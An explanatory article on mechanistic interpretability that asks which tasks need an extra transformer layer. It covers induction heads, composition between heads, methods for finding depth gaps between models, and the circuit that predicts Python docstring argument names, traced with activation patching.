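# Finding tasks that need extra transformer layers, and what they show about circuits

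## What an extra layer lets a transformer do

A transformer is a type of neural network, and almost all current language models are transformers. It takes in text and, at each point, gives a probability for each possible next piece. Its layers share one design but have different learned weights, and the text passes through them in a fixed order. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study because of its size, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

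A model's depth is its number of layers. A deeper model can perform more computing steps in sequence, and deeper models tend to predict text better. But a deeper model usually also has more weights, so it is much less obvious which predictions improve because of the additional steps. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs.

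### Inside a forward pass

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. It keeps common strings whole and splits rare ones into several tokens. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a learned table. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small.

The vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the network. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all components so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all information passed between layers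 goes through it. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a component in layer 9 can directly read what one in layer 2 wrote.

Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP works on each position separately. It uses a matrix to expand the position's vector (to 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small), applies a non-linear function to each number, and uses a second matrix to shrink the result back to the width of the residual stream. Only attention heads move information between positions, as Neel Nanda stresses in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. If the prediction at the end of a sentence depends on a word at its start, at least one head has to move information about that word toward the end.

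A head computes where to read from separately from what to move. For the first, it computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to one. For the second, it computes a value vector at each of those positions, takes their weighted average, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values from the residual stream. In GPT-style models, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so position 5 can draw on positions 1 to 5.

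After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at each position into a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

The order of operations inside a layer is where depth comes in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions, given here without the rescaling that modern models apply before each read:

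$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_h\left(x_1^{\,l-1}, \dots, x_i^{\,l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}\left(x_i^{\text{mid}}\right)$$

Here $x_i^{\,l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. Every head in the sum takes the previous layer's output stream as input, and the heads' outputs are combined only when the layer adds them up. A head in layer 5 therefore cannot use the output of another head in layer 5. The layer's MLP does receive the heads' combined output, but the heads of layer 6 are the first that can move the MLP's result to another position.

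A chain of attention heads in which each head needs the previous head's result takes at least as many layers as it has heads. Adding heads to an existing layer lets the model do more lookups in parallel, but it doesn't increase the length of the longest possible chain.

### How a later head uses an earlier one

Elhage and colleagues worked this out on very small models without MLPs, which they could analyse almost completely. They showed that a one-layer model of this kind amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus a set of "skip-trigrams", patterns of the form "A … B, then C", where an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability of C. These patterns can be surprisingly useful, but they cause characteristic errors. A head stores where to attend and how to affect the output as two separate factors, so a single head that raises the probability of both "keep …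 in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

A second layer could simply supply more skip-trigrams. What makes it different in kind is composition, where one head takes the output of an earlier head as part of its input. Since a head reads the stream in three ways, there are three ways to compose:

- In query composition (Q-composition), the earlier head has written something at the current position, and the later head's query includes it.
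- In key composition (K-composition), the earlier head has written something at the positions that the later head might read from, and their keys include it.
- In value composition (V-composition), the earlier head's output becomes part of what the later head moves.

The algebra for the first two is short. Write $x_i$ for the token vector at position $i$ and $o_i$ for what the first-layer heads have added there, and let $W$ be the matrix that combines a second-layer head's query and key weights. Ignoring a constant scale factor, the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

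$$(x_i + o_i)\,W\,(x_j + o_j)^{\mathsf T} = x_i W x_j^{\mathsf T} + o_i W x_j^{\mathsf T} + x_i W o_j^{\mathsf T} + o_i W o_j^{\mathsf T}.$$

A one-layer model has only the term $x_i W x_j^{\mathsf T}$, which compares one token with another. The term $o_i W x_j^{\mathsf T}$ is query composition, $x_i W o_j^{\mathsf T}$ is key composition, and $o_i W o_j^{\mathsf T}$ combines both. With these extra terms, a head's attention can depend on a token's context as well as on the token itself.

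Value composition is more limited. Two value-composed heads move information in two steps, so they behave like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back. A pair could also, in principle, attend to the subject of the previous clause. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models. In the two-layer model they analyzed, removing virtual heads made little difference.

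They also proposed a way to measure composition. For key composition, they multiply the earlier head's output matrix by the later head's query-key matrix, take the size (the Frobenius norm) of the product, divide it by the sizes of the two matrices, and subtract what random matrices of the same shape would give. Most pairs of heads in their model scored low. The first published diagram showed significant composition with just one first-layer head, all of it through keys. They later found a bug in their matrix library, and the corrected diagram shows more composition, including two second-layer heads that also depend on a first-layer head attending to the last several tokens. The main finding, strong key composition with a head that attends to the previous token, still held after the correction.

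### The induction head

The only purpose of that key composition is to continue repeated text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Suppose each word and the full stop in "Mira Voss left. Mira" is one token. A reader would guess "Voss" next, even without having seen the name before.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It writes the previous token's identity into the stream at the current position, in a part of the vector separate from the current token's identity. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, "Mira", and compares it with keys computed from these previous-token identities.

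| Position | Token | Mark after the first layer | Key matches the query "Mira"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | none | no |
| 2 | Voss | preceded by "Mira" | yes |
| 3 | left | preceded by "Voss" | no |
| 4 | . | preceded by "left" | no |
| 5 | Mira | preceded by "." | no |

The head attends to position 2. Its value vector there comes from the token itself, so the head copies "Voss" to position 5 and raises that token's logit. The procedure is the same for any two words.

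A single layer has trouble with this because the mark does not exist yet when its heads read the stream. Suppose the first word changes, so that the string becomes "Dora Voss left. Mira". In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 depends only on "Voss" and its position, and the query at position 5 depends only on "Mira" and its position. The score between them is therefore the same in both strings, although only the original gives any reason to predict "Voss". Attending to position 1 instead does not help. The head can easily match "Mira" with "Mira", but the stream at position 1 contains no information about the next word, and more layers could not add it because attention runs only backwards.

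Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm that uses query composition instead of key composition. It works in models that store each token's position in the residual stream. At the second "Mira", a first-layer head finds the first "Mira" and copies its position. The second-layer head then builds its query from that position plus one. This algorithm also takes two layers, because the second head needs the first head's output.

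To check that the induction heads were running a general procedure, Elhage and colleagues gave their model three consecutive copies of a sequence of random tokens. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour, so that they can be identified in models too large for weight-by-weight analysis. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads formed during a short, abrupt phase early in training, in language models of every size they examined except those with a single layer. During the same phase, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The paper describes the evidence that induction heads cause most of this improvement as strong for small attention-only models and correlational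 for large models.

### Nanda's question

A second layer lets a transformer form induction heads, which raises the question of what a third or fourth layer adds. In a 2022 list of open problems in interpretability, Nanda asked for tasks that a model with n+1 layers can do and a model with n layers cannot, and for the circuit behind the difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), following earlier work, defines a circuit as a sparse part of a model's graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes of this graph are the model's heads and MLPs, and an arrow connects two nodes wherever the output of one can reach the input of the other. Nanda suggested starting by running both models on a lot of text and looking for the tokens where their probabilities differ most. He estimated that the project would take somewhere between several weeks for a beginner and a few months as an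 internship.

Neighbouring entries on the list suggest what he expected to find. One is whether attention-only models with three or four layers contain a circuit with three levels of composition, a chain of three heads in which each needs the result of the one before. (Researchers later traced a candidate, a circuit that fills in argument names in Python docstrings.) Others start from weaknesses of the two-layer induction head. The mark in the worked example identifies a token, but a tokenizer may encode "Claire" as one token after a space and as "Cl" plus "aire" without one. If the two occurrences are encoded differently, no mark matches the second. The current token may also have appeared several times with different successors. After "Mira Voss" and "Mira Lund", a third "Mira" matches two positions equally well. An extra layer might fix either problem, but Nanda warned readers to check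 first that the two-layer model really fails.

In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example of what it lacked, he gave sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts. This criticism is about the list's coverage and doesn't affect the question about depth. Nanda also co-wrote a later collection, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025).

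### "Cannot", "did not learn" and "spreads out"

The word "cannot" in Nanda's question needs care, because people use it for findings of quite different strength.

Saying that a task needs an extra layer literally means that no choice of weights would let a model with fewer layers do it. Only a proof can establish this, and the proof has to specify how large the model may be, since enough width can sometimes make up for missing depth. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the induction task. Finding a circuit that uses two or three layers shows only that this many layers are enough, and someone may later find a way to use fewer. This happened with a harder version of the induction task, where the model has to match the last k tokens instead of the last one.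 Researchers first showed that three layers are enough for any k, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then showed that two are enough.

A weaker claim is that a shallower model did not learn the task in a given training run. This experimental result applies only to the data, random starting weights and length of training used in that run. Weights that solve the task may exist even if training never finds them, and extra layers may help only by making a solution easier to find. The 2024 note on one-layer transformers also reports that in experiments, one-layer models were hard to train on the induction task, while two-layer models learned it. A proof supports that result, but usually there is no proof, and a failure to learn is then weak evidence that the shallower model cannot do the task.

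The third claim is that a particular trained model spreads a computation over many layers. Researchers establish this by looking inside the model, and it is weak evidence of how many layers the task requires. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines an induction pair in GPT-2 Small, with the previous-token head in the fifth layer and the induction head in the sixth. Induction doesn't require six layers, since a two-layer model can do it.

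If a task is impossible at a given depth and size, no training run at that depth and size will learn it. A failed run does not show that the task is impossible, and neither does a computation that happens to stretch over many layers. Nanda suggested comparing the probabilities that two trained models give to the same text. This method finds depth gaps, which are differences in performance between a deeper model and a shallower one of similar width. A depth gap is a fact about two training runs, but Nanda asked for something stronger. Establishing that requires a circuit, some controlled training and, where possible, a proof.

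## Finding text that the deeper model predicts better

Training adjusts a language model to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next, so this probability is the natural thing to compare between a deeper model and a shallower one. An average over a lot of text is not enough. Suppose a four-layer model's average log-probability is 0.1 nats higher than a three-layer model's (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). The deeper model might be slightly better on every token, or it might be 2 nats better on one token in twenty and no better on the rest. Only the second case suggests a particular skill, so the search has to look at single tokens. It goes as follows:

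1. Choose two models that share a tokenizer and a width but have different numbers of layers.
2. Run both on the same text, cut into the same pieces.
3. For each token, subtract the shallower model's log-probability from the deeper model's.
4. Rank the tokens by this difference and read the top few hundred in context.
5. Group the ones that look alike, and write down what they have in common.
6. Write fresh prompts that fit the description, and test both models on them.

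The quantity in step 3 is

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{deep}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{shallow}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. A difference of 0.7 means that the deeper model gave the token about twice as much probability, and 2.3 means about ten times as much.

Both models need the same preceding text because language models predict better with more context. Olsson and colleagues use this effect to measure how well a model learns from context, by comparing its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. If one model had 500 tokens of context and the other had 50, part of $d_t$ would come from that difference.

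*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* started from a search for Python code that a four-layer model predicts better than a three-layer model.

### Choosing the two models

Nanda trained and released twelve toy models that suit this purpose, with one to four layers in each of three designs. One design has only attention heads. The other two add MLPs, one with GELU, a common activation function, and the other with SoLU, which is meant to make individual neurons easier to interpret. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, loads the models under names such as "attn-only-3l". Their residual stream is 512 numbers wide, and Nanda trained them on 22 billion tokens, about a fifth of it Python code. He recommends starting with the code because it has much more structure than ordinary prose.

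Any two models of the same design at neighbouring depths differ by a single layer. Attention-only pairs are the easiest to follow up, because heads in their last layer can only change the output. But these models are small and were trained on little text by current standards, so the three-layer model may lack a skill it would have learned with more training. A fourth layer also adds weights, and separating the effect of the layer from the effect of the weights requires further controls.

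Larger public models can do more interesting things, but few pairs of them share a width. The obvious place to look for one is Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite as having ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Neighbouring sizes usually differ in width, but the 1B and 1.4B models appear to be the exception. Their configurations give both a width of 2,048, with 16 layers in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. The model names include only the parameter count, so it helps to check these values in the configuration files before starting. Even this pair is a less clean comparison than the toy models, because it differs by eight layers at once and the larger model also has more heads in each layer.

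### Flooring the log-probabilities

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the largest values of $d_t$ tend to come from tokens to which the shallower model gave almost no probability, whether or not the deeper model predicted them well. To limit this effect, Nanda suggested cutting the log-probabilities off at about −6 when a reader asked him how to find interesting behaviour in a small model. Anything lower then counts as −6, a probability of about 1 in 400.

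Two invented tokens show the effect.

| | Deeper model's probability | Shallower model's probability | Raw difference (nats) | Difference with floor at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Token B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The raw ranking puts token A far ahead of token B, even though the deeper model gave token A a probability of only 1% and the shallower model gave it far less. Token A might be a rare surname that neither model predicted. The search is meant to find tokens like B, which the deeper model predicts much better than the shallower one does. Applying the floor ranks token B above token A.

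The value of the floor is a rule of thumb. Any floor above about −7.3 would rank token B first, while a floor of −10 would keep token A first, with a difference of 5.4 nats. The difference stays large after flooring when the deeper model predicts a token well and the shallower one predicts it badly. If the deeper model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the shallower one gives it 0.000001, the floored difference is 5.9 nats, close to the maximum of 6.

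One could also compare plain probabilities, as Nanda's original entry described. Token A then scores almost nothing, as it should, but plain probabilities favour text that both models already handle. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 would outrank a rise from 0.002 to 0.2, although the shallower model can already do the task in the first case and can barely do it in the second. Floored logarithms reverse the order, giving the first rise 0.4 nats and the second 4.4.

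### How much of the ranking is noise

The top-ranked tokens can show large differences even when the two models are equally good. Two training runs of the same design end with different weights, because each run starts from random weights and usually sees the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two models with the same number of layers differ only in their seeds, and that this makes $d_t$ vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. In a sample of ten million tokens, the largest difference would typically be about 5.2 standard deviations, or 2.6 nats, which is almost as large as the difference for token B.

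Van der Wal and colleagues provide the best public material on how much seeds matter in models of this type. They took five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each one nine more times with different starting weights and differently composed batches of text. Together with the original runs, this gives ten models of each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent from seed to seed. The individual answers agreed much less. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance:

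$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Between runs of the same size, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of them.

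So two models can have nearly the same average score and still differ on many of the individual items that the search ranks. The figure can't be converted into a noise level for $d_t$, though, because a tiny change in log-probability can flip an answer when two options have almost the same score. The evidence also covers only models with up to 410 million parameters.

A whole training run can also go wrong. At the 410M size, two of the ten seeds had accuracies more than two standard deviations from the mean on at least one benchmark, and the researchers saw sudden spikes in the training loss only in these runs. Anyone who used such a run as the shallower model could mistake the effects of a bad run for those of a missing layer.

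The most direct way to check for false finds is to repeat the search with two models of equal depth and different seeds. Neither model has an extra layer, so every token near the top of that ranking is a false find. Suppose 400 tokens per million show a loss difference above 2.5 nats between a four-layer and a three-layer model, and 150 per million do between two three-layer models. Then seed variation alone would account for more than a third of the finds.

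It is better to compare two seeds at both depths, because deeper models may vary more or less than shallow ones. If $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the variances due to the seed in the shallower and deeper model, the noise in the real search has variance $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2$. Comparing two shallow runs gives $2\sigma_s^2$, and comparing two deep runs gives $2\sigma_d^2$. The average of these two equals the variance in the real search, so it is the right baseline.

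With more runs, one can reduce the noise as well as measure it. Averaging the log-probabilities of five runs at each depth cuts the noise variance to a fifth. A stricter rule keeps a token only if every deep run beats every shallow run on it. If depth made no difference, the runs would rank in random order, and with three runs at each depth about one token in 20 would pass by chance. With ten runs at each depth, one in 184,756 would pass. That is still about 54 tokens in ten million, so a test on new text is needed even with this rule.

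The necessary runs often don't exist. Each of Nanda's twelve toy models is a single run, although models that small are feasible to retrain. The new Pythia seeds stop at 410 million parameters, so the 1B and 1.4B models have one run each. A partial substitute that needs no new training is to compare two late snapshots of the same run, since Pythia includes one for every 1,000 steps after the first 1,000. Two neighbouring snapshots share their starting weights and nearly all their training text, so they differ less than two separate runs would. A gap between models that also appears between such snapshots is very likely noise, but failing to find it there doesn't rule noise out.

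Repetitive documents also distort the count. A file that contains the same odd phrase fifty times can supply fifty of the top hundred tokens, but these amount to one observation. Counting at most one token per document helps. Olsson and colleagues followed a similar rule when they compared models by their log-probabilities on a fixed sample of 10,000 tokens, taking each token from a different sequence. They wanted to chart how whole models change during training, and their sample is too small to catch a rare pattern.

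### From a list of tokens to a task

Suppose 30 of the top 200 tokens are surnames that follow a repeated first name, which suggests a pattern. Their average difference overstates the gap between the models on such surnames, because these 30 made the list by having large differences. Some are there by chance and would have smaller differences with another seed.

To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher has to describe the pattern using only the text, for example as a short program that finds every surname after a repeated first name. The researcher then runs this program on text not used in the search and averages $d_t$ over every match, including those where the shallower model did better. If the average is close to that for ordinary tokens, the pattern was a coincidence. If it is clearly higher, and also clearly higher than the average between two models of equal depth trained from different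 seeds, there is a depth gap worth explaining.

The held-out text must not repeat text from the other half of the split or from the models' training data. Large collections of documents contain copies, including the standard version of the Pile, on which Pythia was trained, and this is why a deduplicated version exists. The same licence notice can appear in both halves of a split. It may also have appeared in training, and a model with more weights can predict it better simply because it memorized more. Prompts with randomly chosen names avoid this problem because no model has seen them before.

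Nanda gives several pieces of advice for writing such prompts. The answer should be a single token. Once the first token of a longer answer is in the text, the rest is much easier to predict and may depend on simpler machinery. It also helps to have one right and one wrong answer, $a$ and $b$, and to measure the model's preference between them. The normalizing constant that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both answers and cancels, so with $z$ for the logits,

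$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b.$$

Nanda's example is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with "Paris" as the right answer and "Rome" as the wrong one. Any model that predicts a European capital will raise both logits, and subtracting one from the other cancels this effect. A second prompt about the Colosseum, with the same number of tokens, swaps the right and wrong answers. If a model gives "Paris" the higher logit in both prompts, it is relying on how common the word is.

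In a search for tasks that need extra layers, the two prompts in such a pair should contain the same words as far as possible, so that only the step being tested differs. One prompt might say that Mira Voss met Tomas Lund and the other that Mira Lund met Tomas Voss, with both ending in a second "Mira". A model that just picks a surname from the context will do no better than chance on the pair. Nanda's one-layer model is useful for checking that no table of word pairs or skip-trigrams could give the answer, since an attention-only model with one layer can use only those.

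Finally, he recommends looking for inputs on which the model fails, because an elaborate explanation can easily fit a simple behaviour. If the deeper model continues repeated names correctly only when the two occurrences are less than 200 tokens apart, the description of its behaviour should include that limit. The deeper model may just attend to tokens further back without doing anything new with them.

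### Removing long paths from one model

Comparing two models always means comparing two training runs, but Elhage and colleagues describe a procedure that needs only one model. They removed all virtual attention heads at once to test whether these heads might matter in aggregate, even though each pair looked unimportant.

The method works on attention-only models and begins by recording where each head attends. With these attention patterns held fixed, each layer is a linear operation on the residual stream. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for what the heads of the two layers do to the token vectors $x$. Leaving aside the rescaling before each layer, the final stream of a two-layer model is

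$$(1 + A_2)(1 + A_1)\,x = x + A_1x + A_2x + A_2A_1x.$$

The term $x$ is the direct path from the token to the output. The terms $A_1x$ and $A_2x$ pass through one head, and $A_2A_1x$ passes through two. In a deeper model the expansion gets long. With four layers of eight heads there is one direct path, 32 paths through one head, 384 through two, 2,048 through three and 4,096 through four. Computing all 6,561 separately would be slow, but a few runs of the model are enough to sort them by length:

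1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Every head now reads only the original token vectors, and the prediction uses only the direct path.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Add the outputs from the previous run to the stream in place of the new ones, and save the new ones. The prediction now includes all paths through at most one head.
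4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition admits paths that are one head longer.

For a model with four layers, the sixth run includes every path and should reproduce the original predictions, which is a convenient test of the code. (In a model with rescaling, this requires saving and reusing the scale factors as well.)

Elhage and colleagues recorded the average loss after each run and took the differences. Since the virtual heads in their two-layer model mattered little, they concluded that the direct path and the individual heads deserved attention first, and among the heads those in the second layer. To turn the procedure into a search, one keeps the log-probability of every token and ranks the tokens by how much they lose when only paths of up to $n$ heads remain:

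$$r_t = \log p_{\text{full}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\le n}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The same floor is useful here, for the same reason.

Earlier the same year, *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) reported a different experiment of this type. It trained attention networks as usual and then tested subsets of paths of one length at a time. Long paths alone did little better than guessing, and the paper concludes that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. This tests what long paths can do without the short ones, but not whether removing the long paths would hurt. A long path could add a correction that is useless by itself but decisive for a few tokens. Such a correction would barely change an average over a task, which is a reason to rank tokens individually.

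The greater limitation is that fixing the attention patterns hides most of what makes a second layer useful. In the string "Mira Voss left. Mira", the induction head copies "Voss" from position 2 to position 5 along a path through one head. The previous-token head made the induction head attend to position 2, and the saved pattern already contains that effect. Removing every path through two or more heads therefore leaves the copying intact. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the procedure detects only value composition, so it would miss induction, the best-known skill that two-layer models have and one-layer models lack.

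The same choice arises when researchers remove a single head. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) distinguishes full ablation, which sets a head's output to zero and lets everything later change, from pattern-preserving ablation, which reuses the attention patterns of an intact run so that only later values change. The two gave similar results in that paper's experiments, but there is no reason to expect this in a depth search. For a previous-token head that feeds an induction head, full ablation should destroy the prediction of "Voss", and pattern-preserving ablation should hardly affect it. Running both shows which tokens depend on the head through queries or keys, because their predictions get worse only under full ablation.

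Elhage and colleagues note that variants of their algorithm could isolate query or key composition. The simplest change is to recompute the attention patterns in each run from the shortened stream instead of fixing them. Each run then limits the length of chains through queries and keys as well as values. With chains of one head, the keys contain no information about the previous token, so the induction head finds no match and the probability of "Voss" falls. With chains of two heads, the probability recovers. However, later heads receive inputs unlike any in training, and this alone will make the model's predictions worse on some tokens.

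Either version shows how one trained model uses its layers, but a shallower model might predict the same tokens in a different way. A pattern found this way is a good candidate, but it still needs to be tested by comparing two models.

### Candidates from Nanda's list

A researcher can also start with a guess about what the deeper model predicts better, then write prompts to test it. This avoids ranking millions of tokens, some of which can rank high by chance. Besides the split words and ambiguous successors mentioned earlier, Nanda lists a third weakness of the two-layer induction head, which may keep copying after a repeated string has ended. The example texts here are invented.

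| Weakness | Example text | What a simple induction head does at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenizer splits the same word differently | "Claire Dunn left. Later, Claire" | Misses "Dunn", because the mark there says "preceded by 'aire'" |
| The same token had different successors | "Doctor Mira Voss met Captain Mira Lund. Captain Mira" | Supports "Voss" and "Lund" equally |
| The repeated string has ended | "Ana yelled 'Stop!' and ran. Ben yelled 'Stop!'" | Predicts "and", which came next the first time |

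In the first case, a head in layer one of a three-layer model could copy "Cl" from the opening "Claire" to the position of "aire", so that this position can represent the whole name. A head in layer two would then mark "Dunn" as preceded by that name, and a head in layer three would find the mark.

Two layers could still be enough. A first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, like the one Elhage and colleagues found, could copy information about both "Cl" and "aire" to the position of "Dunn", and the second layer could learn to associate that combination with the single-token spelling of the name. Any model has to learn from its training text that the two spellings are the same word, so common names make a fairer test than rare ones. If the deeper model predicts better only on rare names, the shallower model probably lacked examples or room to store them.

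A two-layer model could also overcome the second weakness. Matching "Captain Mira" instead of just "Mira" singles out "Lund", and *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers are enough to match the last k tokens. A gap between Nanda's two-layer and three-layer models on this task would therefore reflect what those models learned.

For the third, a two-layer head could learn low match scores whenever the current token is a full stop, an exclamation mark or a quotation mark. But this rule would also switch off induction in the middle of a long repeated passage, where continuing past the full stop is correct. A useful set of prompts needs both short repeated phrases that end and long repeated passages that continue, because a model using the rule will fail on the long ones.

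Another question on the list is whether a two-layer model with MLPs fixes the same three weaknesses. If it does, the missing piece may have been a non-linear step rather than another attention layer. A related question is whether an MLP lets a one-layer model avoid skip-trigram errors such as "keep in bay".

Other entries are about heads more than texts. They include measuring composition scores in the three-layer and four-layer models, checking how much of a later head's query, key or value comes from a particular earlier head, and removing one head at a time while the model reads a lot of text. If removing a head does a lot of damage and it is not an induction head, it would be worth investigating, and the tokens whose predictions worsen most without it could be used in step 5 of the search.

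Nanda asks whether a three-layer attention-only model can learn indirect object identification (completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"), and whether a two-layer model can learn a toy version. He also lists closing brackets, closing HTML tags and forming the acronym of an invented organization as behaviours worth tracing. He did not propose these three as depth gaps, but brackets are practical for testing for one because prompts can nest them to different levels and so can show the level at which each model begins to fail.

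## Tracing the circuit behind a depth gap: argument names in Python docstrings

To try to answer Nanda's question, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, working under his supervision, looked for code that his four-layer attention-only model predicts much better than the three-layer one. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023) describes the clearest example they found and the heads responsible for it. The circuit appears to need only three layers, so the depth gap that led them to it must have some other explanation.

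### The task

A docstring is text at the top of a Python function that explains what the function does. In one common convention, each argument (an input to the function) has its own line, which starts with `:param` and the argument's name. The lines usually follow the order of the arguments in the function's definition, so the next name is easy to guess. In one randomly generated example, a function has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`. Its docstring describes `load` and `size`, then stops after the third `:param`. The four-layer model predicts the right name, here `files`, in about 75% of such prompts.

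At least three algorithms would give this answer:

- Take the name in the previous docstring line (`size`), find it in the definition, and predict the name that follows it there.
- Count the lines, and predict the third argument on the third line.
- Predict a name from the definition that the docstring has not used yet, with a preference for earlier ones.

Heimersheim and Janiak are quite certain that the model uses the first two to some degree, and a brief check suggested that its line counting is less robust. To study the first algorithm alone, they added names to the definition. With two invented names in front and an invented description, the example becomes:

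```
def f(tree, mode, load, size, files, last):
    """green stone paper

    :param load: cold river
    :param size: old window
    :param
```

Counting lines now gives `load`, and the earliest unused name is `tree`. Only the lookup gives `files`. The model does worse on this version, picking the right name in 56% of prompts, compared with 17% for a random choice among the six names.

Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the highest logit of any wrong argument name. It averaged 0.5 over the prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 1.6 times as likely as the strongest wrong one. They chose this measure to leave out how the model predicts that an argument name comes next, rather than a bracket or a comma.

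### Activation patching

To find the heads responsible, Heimersheim and Janiak used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs from it in a single piece of information. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations, the vectors it computes along the way.
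2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved version.
3. Record how much the logit difference changes.

With LD for the logit difference and $a$ for the activation, the effect is

$$\Delta_a = \text{LD}(\text{clean run with } a \text{ set to } a_{\text{corrupted}}) - \text{LD}(\text{clean run}).$$

A large negative value means the activation contains information that differs between the two prompts and that the answer depends on. If an activation is the same in both prompts, patching it has no effect, however important it is.

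*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

The docstring study used three corrupted prompts, each of which leaves the rest of the text intact.

| Corruption | Change in the example | What it helps to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | `files` in the definition becomes a random word | How the answer reaches the end of the prompt |
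| Random definition | `load` and `size` in the definition become random words | How the model recognizes the right place in the definition |
| Random docstring | `load` and `size` in the docstring become random words | How the model knows which name came last |

The choice of replacement words matters. When the researchers replaced `param` with `arg`, they got confusing results because the model treats `param` specially.

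Patching results also depend on the direction of the patch. If the answer requires two heads to work together, corrupting either one in a clean run destroys the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing. If either head is enough by itself, corrupting one has no effect, and restoring one brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Janiak ran nearly all their experiments in both directions and published the plots that contained all the information, which mostly show corrupted activations inserted into clean runs.

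Each search began with patching the whole residual stream at one position between two layers. With the random-answer corruption, patching the stream at `files` in the definition before any of the four layers destroyed the model's performance. After the last layer, only the final position mattered. The fourth layer must therefore copy the answer from the definition to the end of the prompt.

Next, Heimersheim and Janiak patched the output of one head at a time. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 stood out. The labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so both heads are in the fourth layer. From the final `param`, they attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to the right one. Heimersheim and Janiak call them argument mover heads. This modest preference for the right name fits the small average logit difference.

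### How the movers find the right name

The random-definition corruption shows how the model recognizes the right place in the definition. Changing `load` had little effect, but changing `size`, the name just before the answer, destroyed performance. The information about `size` mattered at `size` itself before the first two layers, mainly at the comma after `size` before the third, and at `files` before the fourth.

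Patching single heads again identified the ones that move this information. Head 1.4 writes it at the comma, and head 2.0 then carries it from the comma to `files`. Both mostly attend to the last few tokens, so Heimersheim and Janiak call them fuzzy previous-token heads. After the third layer, the stream at `files` encodes, roughly, that `size` came just before.

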